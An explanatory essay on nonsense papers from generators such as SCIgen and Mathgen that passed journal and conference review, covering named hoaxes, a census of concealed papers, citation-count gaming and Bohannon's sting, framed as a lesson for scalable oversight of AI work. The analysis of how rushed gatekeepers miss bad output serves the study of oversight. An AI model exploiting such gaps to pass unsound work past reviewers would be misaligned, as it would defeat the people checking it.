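# Generated nonsense that passed human review, and what it implies for overseeing AI

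## What is generated nonsense, and what is a gatekeeper supposed to check?

Generated nonsense is text with no coherent meaning that a computer program assembles into the form of a scholarly paper, with an abstract, graphs and a bibliography. The best-known such program is SCIgen, which three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) released in 2005. It produces computer-science papers by inserting random jargon into sentence patterns that the students wrote by hand. Conferences and journals have accepted such papers. *Prevalence of nonsensical algorithmically generated papers in the scientific literature* (Cabanac and Labbé, 2021) reports 243 of them from 19 publishers.

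Scholarly publishing relies on gatekeepers to keep generated nonsense out. A gatekeeper is a person or system that must approve a text before anyone publishes it or acts on it. Editors and reviewers have long done this for papers, and people who use AI now do much the same when they decide whether to rely on a report or code that a model wrote.

### How a paper gets accepted

At a journal, an editor looks at a new manuscript first and can either reject it at once (a "desk rejection") or send it to one or more outside experts, the peer reviewers. The reviewers write reports and recommend a decision, but the editor or editorial board makes it, as explained in *Peer review process and editorial decision making at journals*, a guide from Editage, a company that sells services to authors.

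An editor's first look at a paper need not test whether it is correct. Nature accepts only about 8% of submissions and declines most without peer review, according to Manusights, a manuscript-checking service that cites the journal's own criteria. At this stage, Nature's editors judge whether a result is novel and important, and the journal tells authors that the decision is not a verdict on technical validity.

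Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, which handle papers in one batch on a fixed calendar. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning meeting, received 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 conference, and 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, a little over four each (ICLR, 2026). Reviewers bid on the papers they wanted and had about three weeks to write. Normally, they then discuss the papers with the authors, who can revise them, and send a final recommendation to an area chair, a researcher who oversees the reviewing of a group of papers. In 2026, someone leaked the identities of many authors and reviewers partway through the discussion, so the organisers froze it, restored the scores from before it began, and asked newly assigned area chairs to estimate how each discussion would have ended. The conference accepted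 5,355 papers, which is 27.4% of all submissions, or 39% of the 13,763 that stayed in until a decision.

Many conferences also host workshops, which are smaller and easier to get into. Workshop papers typically present preliminary findings, as Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* notes. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, workshops typically accept 60–70% of submissions, while main conferences accept 20–30%. A claim that a paper "passed peer review at ICLR" could refer to either a workshop or the main conference.

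As for what reviewers should check, the instructions are demanding. ICLR asks them to read the entire paper carefully, look up related work where it helps, and answer four questions:

1. What specific problem does the paper tackle?
2. Is the approach well motivated and well placed in the literature?
3. Does the paper support its claims, which includes whether the results are correct and rigorous?
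4. Does it add knowledge that matters to the field?

ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, likewise tells reviewers to examine the "correctness and merits" of each submission. A SCIgen paper ought to fail the first question, because it addresses no problem.

Reading, judging and deciding are separate steps, and different people often carry them out. A nonsense paper can get in because nobody read it, because a reader took it for real work, or because a reviewer objected and the person in charge accepted it anyway. These failures look identical from outside, but they need largely different remedies. Better training for reviewers doesn't help when no reviewer opened the paper or when an editor ignored a reviewer's correct objection.

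### Markov chains

Programmers had two main ways of generating meaningless text before language models. The older one is the Markov chain, which picks each word at random, with odds that depend only on the last few words. The number of words it looks back, *k*, is the order of the chain:

P(next word | everything so far) = P(next word | last *k* words)

The odds come from counting which words follow which in a source text. Labbé, Labbé and Portet, in *Detection of computer generated papers in scientific literature*, use Tony Blair's speeches as British prime minister, about 1.5 million words. The pair "majority of" occurs 246 times in the speeches, and "people" follows it 69 times. A chain that looks back two words will therefore continue "majority of" with "people" with probability 69/246, or about 0.28. If it picks "people", it then chooses the next word from those that follow "of people"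 in the speeches, and so on.

Labbé and colleagues also show the output of a chain trained on Barack Obama's State of the Union addresses, which includes a proposal to "extend tax credits to drink, honey". Neighbouring words often fit together because Obama used them together, but nothing keeps a sentence on one subject, and the grammar often breaks. Using more of the preceding words to choose the next one helps only to a limited extent, because most longer sequences are so rare, even in a large collection, that their counts provide little information. Labbé and colleagues think a human reader spots this kind of text easily.

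### Grammar-based generators

A grammar-based generator starts with a placeholder for the complete text. It then applies rules that replace each placeholder with words, further placeholders or both, until only words remain. Where several rules could replace the same placeholder, each has a set probability, and those probabilities add up to 1. This kind of grammar is called a probabilistic context-free grammar. *Grammars for Generative Art (Part I)* (2008) explains that "context-free" means a rule applies to its placeholder whatever the surrounding text.

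Labbé and colleagues give a toy grammar that imitates Winston Churchill's wartime "We shall fight on the beaches" speech. Here it is with the placeholders spelled out in capitals:

| Placeholder | Replacement | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| SENTENCE | CLAUSE, then a full stop | 1 |
| CLAUSE | We shall VERB in the PLACE | 1/4 |
| CLAUSE | We shall VERB in the PLACE, CLAUSE | 1/2 |
| CLAUSE | We shall VERB in the PLACE and in the PLACE, CLAUSE | 1/4 |
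| VERB | sing, fight, drop, dance, flight, dig | 1/6 each |
| PLACE | seas, oceans, air, fields, streets, hills | 1/6 each |

Take the sentence "We shall fight in the hills." The program has only one way to begin, so the opening step has probability 1. It must then choose the shortest clause (1/4), the verb "fight" (1/6) and the place "hills" (1/6). The choices are independent, so the probabilities multiply:

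1 × 1/4 × 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/144

Sentences grow because two of the clause rules contain CLAUSE again. Each clause has a 1/4 chance of being the last, so the average sentence has four clauses. Any particular long sentence is very unlikely. Even the two-clause sentence "We shall fight in the air, we shall dig in the seas." has a probability of only 1/10,368. The program therefore doesn't repeat itself much, even with only a dozen words in two lists and a handful of patterns.

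Rules that refer to themselves need care because they can keep a program producing text forever. Labbé and colleagues mention a grammar in which a symbol turns into two copies of itself with probability 2/3 and stops with probability 1/3. The chance *p* that it finishes satisfies *p* = 1/3 + (2/3)*p*², and the solution that applies is 1/2, so the program would run forever half the time.

The Churchill grammar also lists "flight" as a verb, apparently by mistake, so about one clause in six comes out as "We shall flight in the…". The program cannot detect the error. Any correctness in its output comes from the person who wrote the rules, and the same is true of SCIgen.

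### How SCIgen builds a paper

SCIgen scales the same method up to about 3,000 rules, according to *Grammars for Generative Art (Part I)*. Jeremy Stribling, Dan Aguayo and Max Krohn built it in a week or two between class projects, according to MIT News' *How three MIT students fooled the world of scientific journals*. It grew out of a generator of high-school essays at SparkNotes, an online study guide that Krohn had co-founded. MIT News compares SCIgen to Mad Libs, the party game in which players fill in the blanks in a story they haven't seen. Unlike the blanks in Mad Libs, SCIgen's are nested. Nate Eldredge, who reused some of its code in Mathgen, a generator of mathematics papers, describes a template in which the text that fills a blank can contain more blanks.

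*Detecting Automatically Generated Sentences with Grammatical Structure Similarity*, by Nguyen and Labbé, reproduces some of the rules that generate such text. One of the simplest has two blanks, an adjective and a noun, and yields "The implications of relational epistemologies have been far-reaching and pervasive." In another, "a novel SYSTEM for the ACT", one blank can contain another. SYSTEM can become "algorithm", "framework" or "heuristic". ACT can become "analysis of" some THING, and THING can become "compilers", "IPv6" or another entry in a long list. The rule produces phrases such as "a novel system for the analysis of gigabit switches", which would not look odd in a real abstract.

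Rules also govern the paper as a whole. Labbé and colleagues describe a nearly fixed order: title, authors and institutions, abstract, introduction, related work, a model, its implementation and evaluation, a conclusion and a bibliography. The opening sentence comes from a small set of patterns. *Rooter*, the paper that made SCIgen famous, begins "Many physicists would agree that, had it not been for congestion control", then says that the evaluation of web browsers might never have happened. In the quoted words, "physicists" and "congestion control" were inserted into a ready-made pattern.

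The same hand-written grammar forms the graphs, figures and citations, according to the project's home page, MIT CSAIL's *SCIgen*. It also has rules for discussing the paper's results. After a random graph, the text may mention a heavy tail in the curve, attribute unstable behaviour to bugs, or state that "operator error alone cannot account for these results". Real authors make such remarks about real graphs, but the program picks them at random, so the curve may or may not have the heavy tail that the text mentions.

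Labbé and colleagues say this method gives the text "a semblance of coherence". They attribute its natural look to the hand-made parts, which make up a fair share of every paper. Three people who knew how computer-science papers sound wrote those parts. But no rule makes the evidence in the evaluation relevant to the claims in the introduction.

### What the surface can and cannot tell a reader

A surface feature is a property that a reader can judge without testing the claims, such as grammar, jargon, layout, length, or a confident tone. A paper is sound if its claims are true and its evidence supports them. SCIgen generates papers that have only the surface features. *Algorithmic Detection of Computer Generated Text* (2010) describes SCIgen's papers as practically indistinguishable from human ones until someone with the right background tries to understand them. A competent reader can therefore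 detect generated nonsense by trying to follow the argument, without running any experiments.

That test is too weak for fluent but unsound text, whose sentences make sense but whose claims are false, invented or unsupported. ICLR found that many of its 2026 submissions cited documents that did not exist or got the details of real ones badly wrong, and it attributed the problem to the use of language models. An invented reference can look exactly like a genuine one, so the reader has to look it up to tell the difference.

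A gatekeeper who approves a SCIgen paper cannot have tested its claims, since there was nothing coherent to test, so approval is strong evidence that checking failed. Rejection is only weak evidence that checking works, because someone who rejects every SCIgen paper might still pass an invented reference or a fabricated result.

### Two ways to be wrong

ICLR searched for invented references with a program that extracted each submission's references and looked for them in bibliographic databases and on the web. The program also flagged genuine references, for example when authors had translated the title of a foreign-language paper into English. Area chairs therefore went through the flagged references, and the program chairs rechecked them all by hand. At least three people looked at every flagged paper before the conference rejected any.

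The miss rate of a checker, human or machine, is the share of bad texts that it passes. Its false alarm rate is the share of good texts that it flags as bad. Either number alone is close to useless, because a checker that rejects everything has a miss rate of zero.

A checker's usefulness also depends on what share of the texts are bad. Suppose 20 papers in a pile of 1,000 are bad, and a checker has a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 5%. It catches 18 of the 20 bad papers but also flags 49 of the 980 good ones, so nearly three-quarters of the papers it flags are good. When bad papers are rare, even a fairly accurate checker leaves someone with a lot of false alarms to sort out.

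A venue's acceptance rate is neither of these numbers. A journal can reject nine papers in ten for being dull and still have a high miss rate for false papers. Editors seldom know their miss rate, because to calculate it they would need to know which accepted papers were bad.

### Scalable oversight

People who supervise AI systems face a similar difficulty. Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let people judge AI work correctly when they could not do or fully check that work unaided. The term goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, who used it more narrowly, for the problem of training a system towards a goal when it is impractical for people to judge its behaviour properly very often. Their example was a cleaning robot that should throw away sweet wrappers but set aside a lost phone. The robot can check by asking people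 whether they have lost anything, but it cannot ask about every object. As models took on harder work, people's lack of expertise became as much of a concern as their lack of time.

Peer review is a natural comparison for AI oversight because in both, a busy reader with partial knowledge has to decide whether to approve work that others produced. An ICLR reviewer with four papers and three weeks cannot rerun every experiment, and has to decide what to take on trust. The comparison is imperfect because reviewers and authors are supposed to be peers, so a reviewer could often have done the work given enough time, whereas scalable oversight has to cope with output beyond the overseer's own ability. Some conferences also have reasons to accept bad papers that are unrelated to how hard the papers are to judge. Generated nonsense is still useful for studying review because it should indisputably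 be rejected, so each acceptance counts as a miss.

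## Which computer-generated papers were accepted, and how many?

Conferences and journals have accepted hundreds of computer-generated papers that nobody has admitted submitting. These papers stayed in publishers' databases, sometimes for years. There are also about a dozen well-known hoaxes, by people who wanted to embarrass a conference or journal and announced the hoax as soon as it had worked. The hoaxes are much better documented because the hoaxers published what they had sent and what the venue replied.

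### "Rooter" and its imitators

SCIgen's creators were annoyed by conferences that flooded researchers with email invitations and, they suspected, accepted whatever was submitted. In 2005 they sent two generated papers to one of these, the World Multiconference on Systemics, Cybernetics and Informatics (WMSCI). According to MIT News' *Prank research paper makes the grade*, WMSCI accepted "Rooter: A Methodology for the Typical Unification of Access Points and Redundancy" as a "non-reviewed paper" and rejected "The Influence of Probabilistic Methodologies on Networking". Both were meaningless text from the same program, so merit cannot explain the difference. None of the three reviewers WMSCI had assigned to "Rooter" sent in an opinion.

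WMSCI withdrew the students' invitation after the press picked up the story. They went to Orlando anyway, with about $2,400 that 165 people had donated in 72 hours through the MIT CSAIL project page. They rented a room in the conference hotel and gave three randomly generated talks under fake names, wearing fake moustaches. MIT News reported ten years later that the affair also led the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that publishes and sponsors many conferences, to stop sponsoring WMSCI.

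Others soon tried the same thing. Mathias Uslar got a SCIgen paper into the IPSI-BG conference, and Genco Gulan got one into a symposium on interactive media design. In 2007, students at Sharif University of Technology in Iran got one, "Cooperative, Compact Algorithms for Randomized Algorithms", into *Applied Mathematics and Computation*, a journal of the large publisher Elsevier. They used the surname MosallahNejad, Persian for "from an armed breed". Elsevier took the paper down when it learned of the joke, and the title in the journal's records now begins with "REMOVED".

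In Russia, the biologist Mikhail Gelfand submitted a translation of "Rooter" to the *Journal of Scientific Publications of Aspirants and Doctorants*, where PhD candidates were paying 4,000 roubles to publish. The journal had official accreditation but apparently no peer review. It published the paper in August 2008 and lost its accreditation two weeks later. No other venue in these hoaxes is known to have been penalized as heavily.

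A hoaxer who called himself Herbert Schlangemann, after a Swedish short film, targeted conferences that carried the IEEE's name. In 2008 the International Conference on Computer Science and Software Engineering, which the IEEE co-sponsored in Wuhan, China, accepted his SCIgen paper "Towards the Simulation of E-Commerce". The organisers also invited him to chair a session, based on a fictional CV. The paper was briefly available in IEEE Xplore, the IEEE's database of publications. The following year another IEEE co-sponsored conference in Wuhan, on e-business and information security, accepted his "PlusPug: A Methodology for the Improvement of Local-Area Networks" for oral presentation. Both conferences later withdrew the papers from their proceedings and removed the names of their organising committees and keynote speakers from their websites.

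In June 2009, the networking conference ICSNC accepted "Optimizing Throughput by Modified IPv6 Headers", most of which SCIgen had generated. On his Hochschule Kaiserslautern page, *A take on bogus conferences*, the professor Eugen Staab reproduces the acceptance email with three sets of comments, some of them quite critical. He advised colleagues to stop spending public money on such events.

### Journals that charged a fee

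Philip Davis, a PhD student at Cornell University, and Kent Anderson, an executive at the *New England Journal of Medicine*, wanted to test whether a journal that promised peer review would carry it out. They picked Bentham Science Publishers because it had persistently emailed researchers for manuscripts. In January 2009 they sent a SCIgen paper, "Deconstructing Access Points", to Bentham's *Open Information Science Journal*, giving their affiliation as the Center for Research in Applied Phrenology, or CRAP.

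In June, Bentham told Davis that the paper had passed peer review and asked for $800, Grant reported in *OA publisher accepts fake paper* (*The Scientist*). Davis received no reviewer comments. He withdrew the paper, telling Bentham he had found "several errors" in it. The journal's editor-in-chief, Bambang Parmanto, resigned after reading about the hoax and said he had never seen the manuscript, according to Grant's follow-up, *Editors quit after fake paper flap*. An editorial board member at another Bentham journal also resigned.

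Earlier that year Davis had sent a different SCIgen paper to Bentham's *Open Software Engineering Journal*, which rejected it after what looked to him like a real review. Another Bentham journal accepted the same sort of nonsense, so a publisher's name is a poor guide to what any one of its journals checks.

Nate Eldredge tested his mathematics generator, Mathgen, on *Advances in Pure Mathematics*, which he chose because it had the most impressive-sounding title of the journals in his spam folder. On 3 August 2012 he submitted "Independent, Negative, Canonically Turing Arrows of Equations and Problems in Applied Formal PDE" under the name of Professor Marcie Rathke of the University of Southern North Dakota at Hoople, who does not exist (Eldredge, *Mathgen paper accepted!*, 2012). The journal accepted the paper ten days later with a list of revisions to make, according to Gizmodo, and asked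 for a $500 fee. Eldredge did not publish it, partly because of the fee but mostly for the sake of academic integrity (Harvey Mudd College, *Alumnus Spoofs Math Journal With Computer-Generated Paper*, 2012). The publisher sent Rathke Christmas greetings that December, and the journal later invited Eldredge to join its editorial board.

The mathematician Stefan Friedl, then at the University of Cologne, also submitted a computer-generated paper, "On the uniqueness of prime, Jacobi functors". The *Journal of Algebra and Number Theory Academia* accepted it based on an entirely favourable referee's report, which Eldredge posted on his site. The journal sold subscriptions for $300 a year and charged authors $20 a page.

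Davis and Anderson thought their case pointed to a problem with open-access journals, which are free to read and often charge the author instead. A publisher that earns money from each acceptance has a reason to accept more papers. Peter Suber, an advocate of open access, replied that many subscription journals charge authors too, as Friedl's did. The concealed papers found later support Suber's point. Cyril Labbé, the computer scientist who found them, noted that all of them were in publications that readers or libraries paid for.

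The hoaxes are weak evidence about scholarly publishing in general, because the hoaxers mostly chose venues they already distrusted, and someone whose fake paper is rejected has little to announce. The hoaxes did show that some venues would accept meaningless text, including venues that claimed to review it.

### The papers nobody owned up to

Cyril Labbé, then at Joseph Fourier University in Grenoble, found the first large group of concealed papers by searching for vocabulary typical of SCIgen. He reported 85 of them to the IEEE shortly before he and Dominique Labbé published *Duplicate and fake publications in the scientific literature* in 2012. The IEEE removed the papers promptly but didn't publicise the removal.

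In December 2013 Labbé reported a further batch to the IEEE. He had also privately informed the publisher Springer about papers in its proceedings. Nature's *Publishers withdraw more than 120 gibberish papers* (2014) made the story public in February 2014, counting more than 100 papers from the IEEE and 16 from Springer. The papers had appeared between 2008 and 2013 in the proceedings of more than 30 conferences. The IEEE figure may include some or all of the first 85, so the two figures should not be added together.

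One of the papers, "TIC: a methodology for the construction of e-commerce", came from a 2013 engineering conference in Chengdu, China. According to its abstract, the paper concentrates on "disproving that spreadsheets can be made knowledge-based, empathic, and compact". The conference said on its website that it reviewed all manuscripts for "merits and contents". Springer confirmed that its proceedings had been peer reviewed. The IEEE would not tell Nature whether the conferences concerned were supposed to review submissions.

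Most of the conferences took place in China, and most of the papers named authors with Chinese affiliations. Who submitted them is much less clear. Labbé wrote to many of the editors and authors and got few replies. One editor told Labbé he had never worked for the conference that listed him as a programme chair. One author claimed to have submitted his paper to test a conference, then stopped answering. Another named author told Nature that he first heard of the paper in December 2013, when the organisers contacted his university, and that he did not know why his name was on it.

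Richard Van Noorden, who reported the story, argued in the comments that the papers can't have been meant to expose weak reviewing, since whoever submitted them would then have revealed the trick. That seems right for most of them, but it leaves the motive open. The Scholarly Kitchen (2014), a blog about academic publishing, took the use of real scientists' names as a sign of fraud, probably by people who wanted longer CVs. Its readers suggested other motives, including tax-deductible travel and invitation letters for visas. Labbé did not know the motive in 2014, but a year later he said that academics and students in China had bought many of the papers to pad their publication records. This fits the affiliations better than a prank does. Still, a real name on a paper is weak evidence against that person, since at least one person named said he knew nothing about it.

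Unlike the hoaxes, these papers reached databases that libraries pay for. Free services had indexed them too, but *Duplicate and fake publications in the scientific literature* points out that anyone can interfere with those, whereas people generally trust the paid services to guarantee what they sell.

### The 2021 census

Labbé could not download every paper in the subscription databases, so he knew in 2014 that he might have missed some. Seven years later Cabanac and Labbé ran the first systematic search for SCIgen papers across the literature, and this produced the figure of 243 papers from 19 publishers. They also checked what the publishers had done about each one:

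| What the publisher had done by 2021 | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Retracted the paper formally | 12 | 5% |
| Removed it without saying so | 34 | 14% |
| Left it in place with no warning | 197 | 81% |

Some of the 197 were still on sale.

The census of 243 SCIgen papers is incomplete. Publishers had dealt with only 46 of the 243, but the IEEE and Springer had announced the removal of more than 120 papers in 2014. If they removed all of those, the census is missing at least 74 of them, and there are at least 317 known SCIgen papers. This total excludes any papers that both searches missed.

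Cabanac and Labbé estimate that SCIgen papers make up 75 in every million papers in information and computing sciences, or about one in 13,000, but they are not spread evenly. One reader of The Scholarly Kitchen objected in 2014 that 120 fakes meant little without the total number of papers in the 30 proceedings. Another noted that the Chengdu proceedings contained about 500 papers. If all 30 were that large, they would have held 15,000 papers, and the fakes would be 0.8% of the total. This is a rough guess, but it is about a hundred times the rate for the field as a whole, and smaller proceedings would make the share higher still. The average for the field is therefore a poor guide to the conferences where the fakes appeared, some of which must have been very easy to get into.

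### Citations from papers that mean nothing

A paper can be useful to a fraudster even if nobody reads it, because databases count its references. Labbé demonstrated this in 2010 with an invented scientist called Ike Antkare. He generated 102 SCIgen papers under Antkare's name, had them cite one another, and put them where Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, would index them.

He targeted the h-index, a common measure of a researcher's output. It is the largest number *h* for which *h* of the researcher's papers have at least *h* citations each. If someone posts *n* papers that each cite all the others, every paper has *n* − 1 citations, so their h-index is *n* − 1. With 102 papers, it could reach 101. Google Scholar calculated an h-index of 94 for Antkare, which made him the 21st most highly cited scientist in the world at the time, ahead of Albert Einstein.

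No editor or reviewer had approved Antkare's papers, so the experiment exposed a weakness in automatic citation counting, not in peer review. Researchers at the University of Granada then showed that real people could benefit from this weakness. They uploaded six fake papers with long lists of references to their own earlier work, and their citation scores in Google Scholar went up.

Cabanac and Labbé found that in some of the papers in the census, someone had edited SCIgen's invented bibliography to include genuine publications. The text was still nonsense, but a database that indexed such a paper would credit the people it cited. Publication in proceedings also gets these citations into the paid databases, which take their information from publishers. The text doesn't matter for this purpose, and the person who submits the paper would presumably prefer that nobody read it.

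A similar paper, "Estimate The Efficiency Of Multiprocessor's Cash Memory Work Algorithms", appeared at an IEEE conference in 2021, after the census. Cabanac and Labbé pointed out on PubPeer, a website where researchers comment on published papers, that parts of it looked like SCIgen output and that the authors cited themselves extensively. According to Retraction Watch (2021), a site that reports on withdrawn papers, one author denied using SCIgen and described the article as a thesis paper from a university in Kazakhstan. The IEEE removed the paper.

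### What publishers have done since

A formal retraction leaves a public notice that readers should not rely on the paper. If a publisher just deletes the page, anyone who has already downloaded or cited the paper can't find out what was wrong with it. The IEEE removed articles this way in 2014, leaving no explanation on their web pages.

A reader of The Scholarly Kitchen found "TIC" still listed in the table of contents of the Chengdu proceedings. DocCheck, a German medical site, reported that the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* had found another database still selling papers that the IEEE had deleted.

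By 2021 the IEEE had at least posted a notice for the paper from Kazakhstan, stating that the paper violated its "Publication Principles" and that nobody should use or cite it. The notice doesn't mention computer-generated text, so readers can't tell from it whether the problem was nonsense, plagiarism or something else.

The IEEE said in 2014 that it had refined its processes to keep such papers out. The Scholarly Kitchen doubted this, because Labbé had found a second batch after the IEEE removed the first. The second batch alone doesn't justify the doubt, since some of those papers could have been published before 2012. The Chengdu paper is better evidence because it dates from 2013, after the IEEE had removed the first 85. The 2021 paper shows that at least one more text with apparent SCIgen passages got through years later.

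Springer contacted the editors of the affected proceedings and tried to reach the authors. In 2015 it released SciDetect, a program developed with Labbé that checks manuscripts for text from SCIgen and similar generators, and added it to its production process. It also funded a graduate student in Labbé's laboratory. Outside the publishing houses, Cabanac built the Problematic Paper Screener, which searches 130 million papers every week for signs of fakery, according to Social Science Space. Publishers still have to act on what such searches find, and they had taken no action on four out of five papers in the 2021 census.

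*How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026) found that publishers' retraction records and policies still vary. The Association for Computing Machinery, a major publisher of computer-science conference papers, keeps some removed works in a "dark archive" that outsiders cannot inspect. The study covers retractions of all kinds, not just those of generated papers, but the policy means that outsiders cannot count or examine any generated papers held there.

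### Why the counts do not give a miss rate

The census measures the prevalence of nonsense among published papers, which was 75 in a million. Calculating how often reviewers miss nonsense would also require the number of nonsense papers submitted, including those rejected, and nobody has that number. The low prevalence therefore doesn't show that reviewers catch nearly everything.

A low prevalence of computer-generated papers could mean that reviewing works well or that few people submit nonsense. The census cannot separate the two because it does not count rejected submissions. Assuming that the 243 papers in the census are all that were accepted, the miss rate would be 97% if people had submitted 250 and 1% if they had submitted 24,300. The published literature would look the same in both cases.

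A hoaxer who sends one paper to many journals knows the number of submissions and can work out a miss rate, which can't be calculated from any of the larger counts. In 2014 Mark Shrime, a graduate student at Harvard, used a random text generator to write "Cuckoo for Cocoa Puffs?", a paper supposedly about breakfast cereals and the role of their cacao extract in surgery and tumours. He listed the authors as Pinkerton LeBrain and Orson Welles and submitted it to 37 medical journals. Seventeen accepted it, a miss rate of 46%. That figure applies only to this paper and the journals Shrime chose, and can't be generalized to computer science or to medical journals as a whole.

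## Did anyone read these papers before accepting them?

Seventeen of 37 medical journals accepted Mark Shrime's paper about breakfast cereal, but that count doesn't reveal whether anyone at the 17 had read it. The chance that a venue accepts a bad paper is the sum of three routes, namely an unread paper, a missed fault and an overruled objection:

P(accept) = P(unread) + P(read) × P(missed) + P(read) × P(noticed) × P(overruled)

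P(missed) is the chance that a reader overlooks the fault, and P(noticed) is 1 − P(missed). P(overruled) is the chance that the venue accepts the paper after a reader notices the fault. For simplicity, the formula assumes that a venue accepts every paper that nobody reads and every paper in which its readers find nothing wrong. Real venues sometimes reject such papers for being dull or off topic.

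### Papers that nobody can have read

WMSCI admitted that nobody had reviewed "Rooter". Most venues don't admit this, but some have accepted papers that no reader could have taken for real work.

In 2013 Navin Kabra, a software professional in Pune, India, submitted a paper on predicting box-office performance to a conference run from Bhubaneswar. The introduction included a warning that the paper contained computer-generated gibberish. The paper also had 19 lines about the Bollywood film *Sholay* and 19 lines from the Hollywood comedy *My Cousin Vinny*. The conference accepted it, then apologised and blamed human error by its coordinators.

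Christoph Bartneck, of the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, wrote a nuclear-physics paper in 2016 by starting each sentence and letting his phone's auto-complete suggest the rest. One nonsensical sentence begins "The atoms of a better universe will have the right for the same". A physics conference accepted the paper within three hours and asked for a registration fee of $1,099.

In 2014, Peter Vamplew, an Australian computer scientist, was angry that the *International Journal of Advanced Computer Technology* kept emailing him, so he sent it a joke paper that two other computer scientists had written a decade earlier. The paper's entire text is a rude demand to be taken off a mailing list, repeated over and over. The journal rated the paper's suitability as "excellent" and asked for more recent references and minor reformatting. Evidently a journal can send out what looks like a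 review when nobody has read the paper, so comments about references and layout are poor evidence that anyone did.

### What the surviving reviews show

The conference that accepted Herbert Schlangemann's "Towards the Simulation of E-Commerce" sent him a four-sentence review. The first two sentences summarise the paper in its own phrases. For example, they treat as findings the claims that a "much-touted amphibious algorithm" is impossible and that a rival algorithm works. The reviewer then praises the authors for analysing important features "insightfully", and recommends that they develop their ideas more cogently, organise them more logically and connect them with clear transitions.

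The praise and the advice closely follow the scoring guide for the essay section of the GRE, an American entrance test for graduate school. The guide says a top essay "develops ideas cogently, organizes them logically, and connects them with clear transitions". The reviewer even kept the guide's verb endings, telling the authors to develop their ideas and "organizes them more logically". Anyone could have written this review from a few lines of the paper and a stock description of good writing. Somebody must have opened the file, but nothing in the review suggests that they tried to follow the argument, so the case falls somewhere between a paper nobody read and one whose reader missed a fault.

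The referee's comments on Nate Eldredge's Mathgen paper are harder to dismiss. University of Richmond's *Math journal publishes computer-generated fake paper* (2012), a blog post by the physicist Ted Bunn, reproduces all five:

1. The abstract doesn't convey the paper's main idea.
2. The paper is full of notation that the author never explains.
3. Theorem 2.4, one of the main results, needs a proof.
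4. Propositions 3.3 and 3.4 need proofs too.
5. The format doesn't meet the journal's requirements.

The third and fourth comments refer to numbered statements, so whoever wrote them had looked at the body of the paper. In *Why Marcie Rathke is not Alan Sokal* (That's Mathematics), Eldredge argues that the referee plainly recognised the paper as junk, since the whole point of a pure mathematics paper is to state and prove a theorem. He found it incredible that the journal listed these defects and accepted the paper anyway.

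Two of Bunn's readers had other explanations. One noted that the journal had sent only extracts from the referee's comments, whereas mathematics journals usually send a separate report. He suspected that the referee had recommended rejection and that the editor had accepted the paper to collect the fee. Another thought that the editor had written the comments without sending the paper to a referee. Both were speculating, and the letter is consistent with either explanation.

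Eldredge is right that the defects should have been fatal, but the comments don't call the paper meaningless. They are requests for missing proofs and definitions, like those a referee might send to a real author who had been careless. A person can notice every sign of nonsense and still treat the paper as one that needs more work. Better detection wouldn't have helped much, because the journal already had good reasons to reject the paper.

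The referee report on Stefan Friedl's Mathgen paper, which Eldredge reproduces in *Another Mathgen paper accepted* on That's Mathematics, contains no objections. The referee calls the results "original, new and interesting", the paper well written, and the references adequate. The report mentions no theorems and could apply to any other paper. The referee may have read the paper and been fooled, or may not have read it.

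### Bohannon's sting

*Who's Afraid of Peer Review?*, published in Science, describes a much larger test that the journalist John Bohannon ran in 2013. He kept enough records to estimate how often each route led to acceptance.

Bohannon wrote one template for a paper: molecule X, from lichen species Y, inhibits the growth of cancer cell Z. A program filled in the three names from a database and made up authors at non-existent African institutions. The science in every paper was the same apart from the names. SCIgen also fills in templates, but Bohannon wrote his experiments by hand, so his sentences made sense even though the science was unsound. To reject a paper for the right reason, a reader had to compare its claims with its evidence.

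Bohannon meant that comparison to be easy. The caption of the first graph says that the molecule's effect depends on the dose, but the graph shows the same modest effect at every concentration across five orders of magnitude. The treated cells were also in a solution with a lot of ethanol, which kills cells, while the untreated comparison cells were not. In a second experiment, on whether the molecule makes cells more sensitive to radiation, the comparison cells received no radiation, so the result could be due to the radiation alone. The paper ends by calling the molecule a promising new cancer drug and appears to advocate skipping clinical trials.

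Two groups of molecular biologists at Harvard reviewed the drafts as a test. The data in early versions were so odd that they seemed to hint at a breakthrough, so Bohannon toned them down to common blunders. The biologists also thought his native English might raise suspicion, so he used Google Translate to put the text into French and back, then corrected the worst mistakes.

Bohannon sent the paper to 304 open-access publishers, one journal each, between January and August 2013. Of these, 167 came from the Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ), which aims to list credible journals, and 121 came from a list of "predatory" publishers kept by the librarian Jeffrey Beall. The other 16 were on both lists. All charged authors to publish. When reviewers raised a scientific problem, he returned a "revised" version with more lichen photographs and more detail about methods, but the same fatal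 faults. When a journal accepted the paper, he withdrew it.

By the time the article went to press, 157 journals had accepted the paper and 98 had rejected it. Another 29 appeared to be abandoned, and 20 were still considering it. Of the 255 journals that reached a decision, 62% accepted the paper. Acceptances took 40 days on average, compared with 24 for rejections.

Big Think's *Science’s Peer Review Sting* reproduces Bohannon's data, which a retired schoolteacher named Akbar Khan had sorted into tables. Counting the entries gives:

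| Sign of review | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82 | 70 |
| Superficial | 59 | 8 |
| Substantial | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 157 | 98 |

In these entries, 103 journals showed some sign of review. Science counts 106, a difference too small to affect what follows, and reports that 70% of them accepted the paper. Most reviews dealt only with layout, formatting and language. Thirty-six recognised a scientific problem, the same as the number of substantial reviews in the table, but journals still accepted 16 of those 36 papers.

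If every acceptance without a sign of review was an unread paper, and every superficial review was by someone who read the paper and missed the faults, the sum comes to:

P(accept) = 82/255 + 59/255 + 16/255 = 0.322 + 0.231 + 0.063 = 0.616

On this interpretation, 52% of the acceptances happened because nobody read the paper, 38% because a reader missed the faults, and 10% because the journal went ahead despite an objection.

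The boundary between the first two groups is uncertain. Bohannon thought acceptances with no sign of review were probably rubber stamps, though an editor could have read the paper without leaving a trace. It is less clear whether the superficial reviewers read the paper, since Vamplew's journal asked for reformatting without anyone reading his. If none of the 59 superficial reviewers read Bohannon's paper, the unread share rises to 141 of 157, or 90%.

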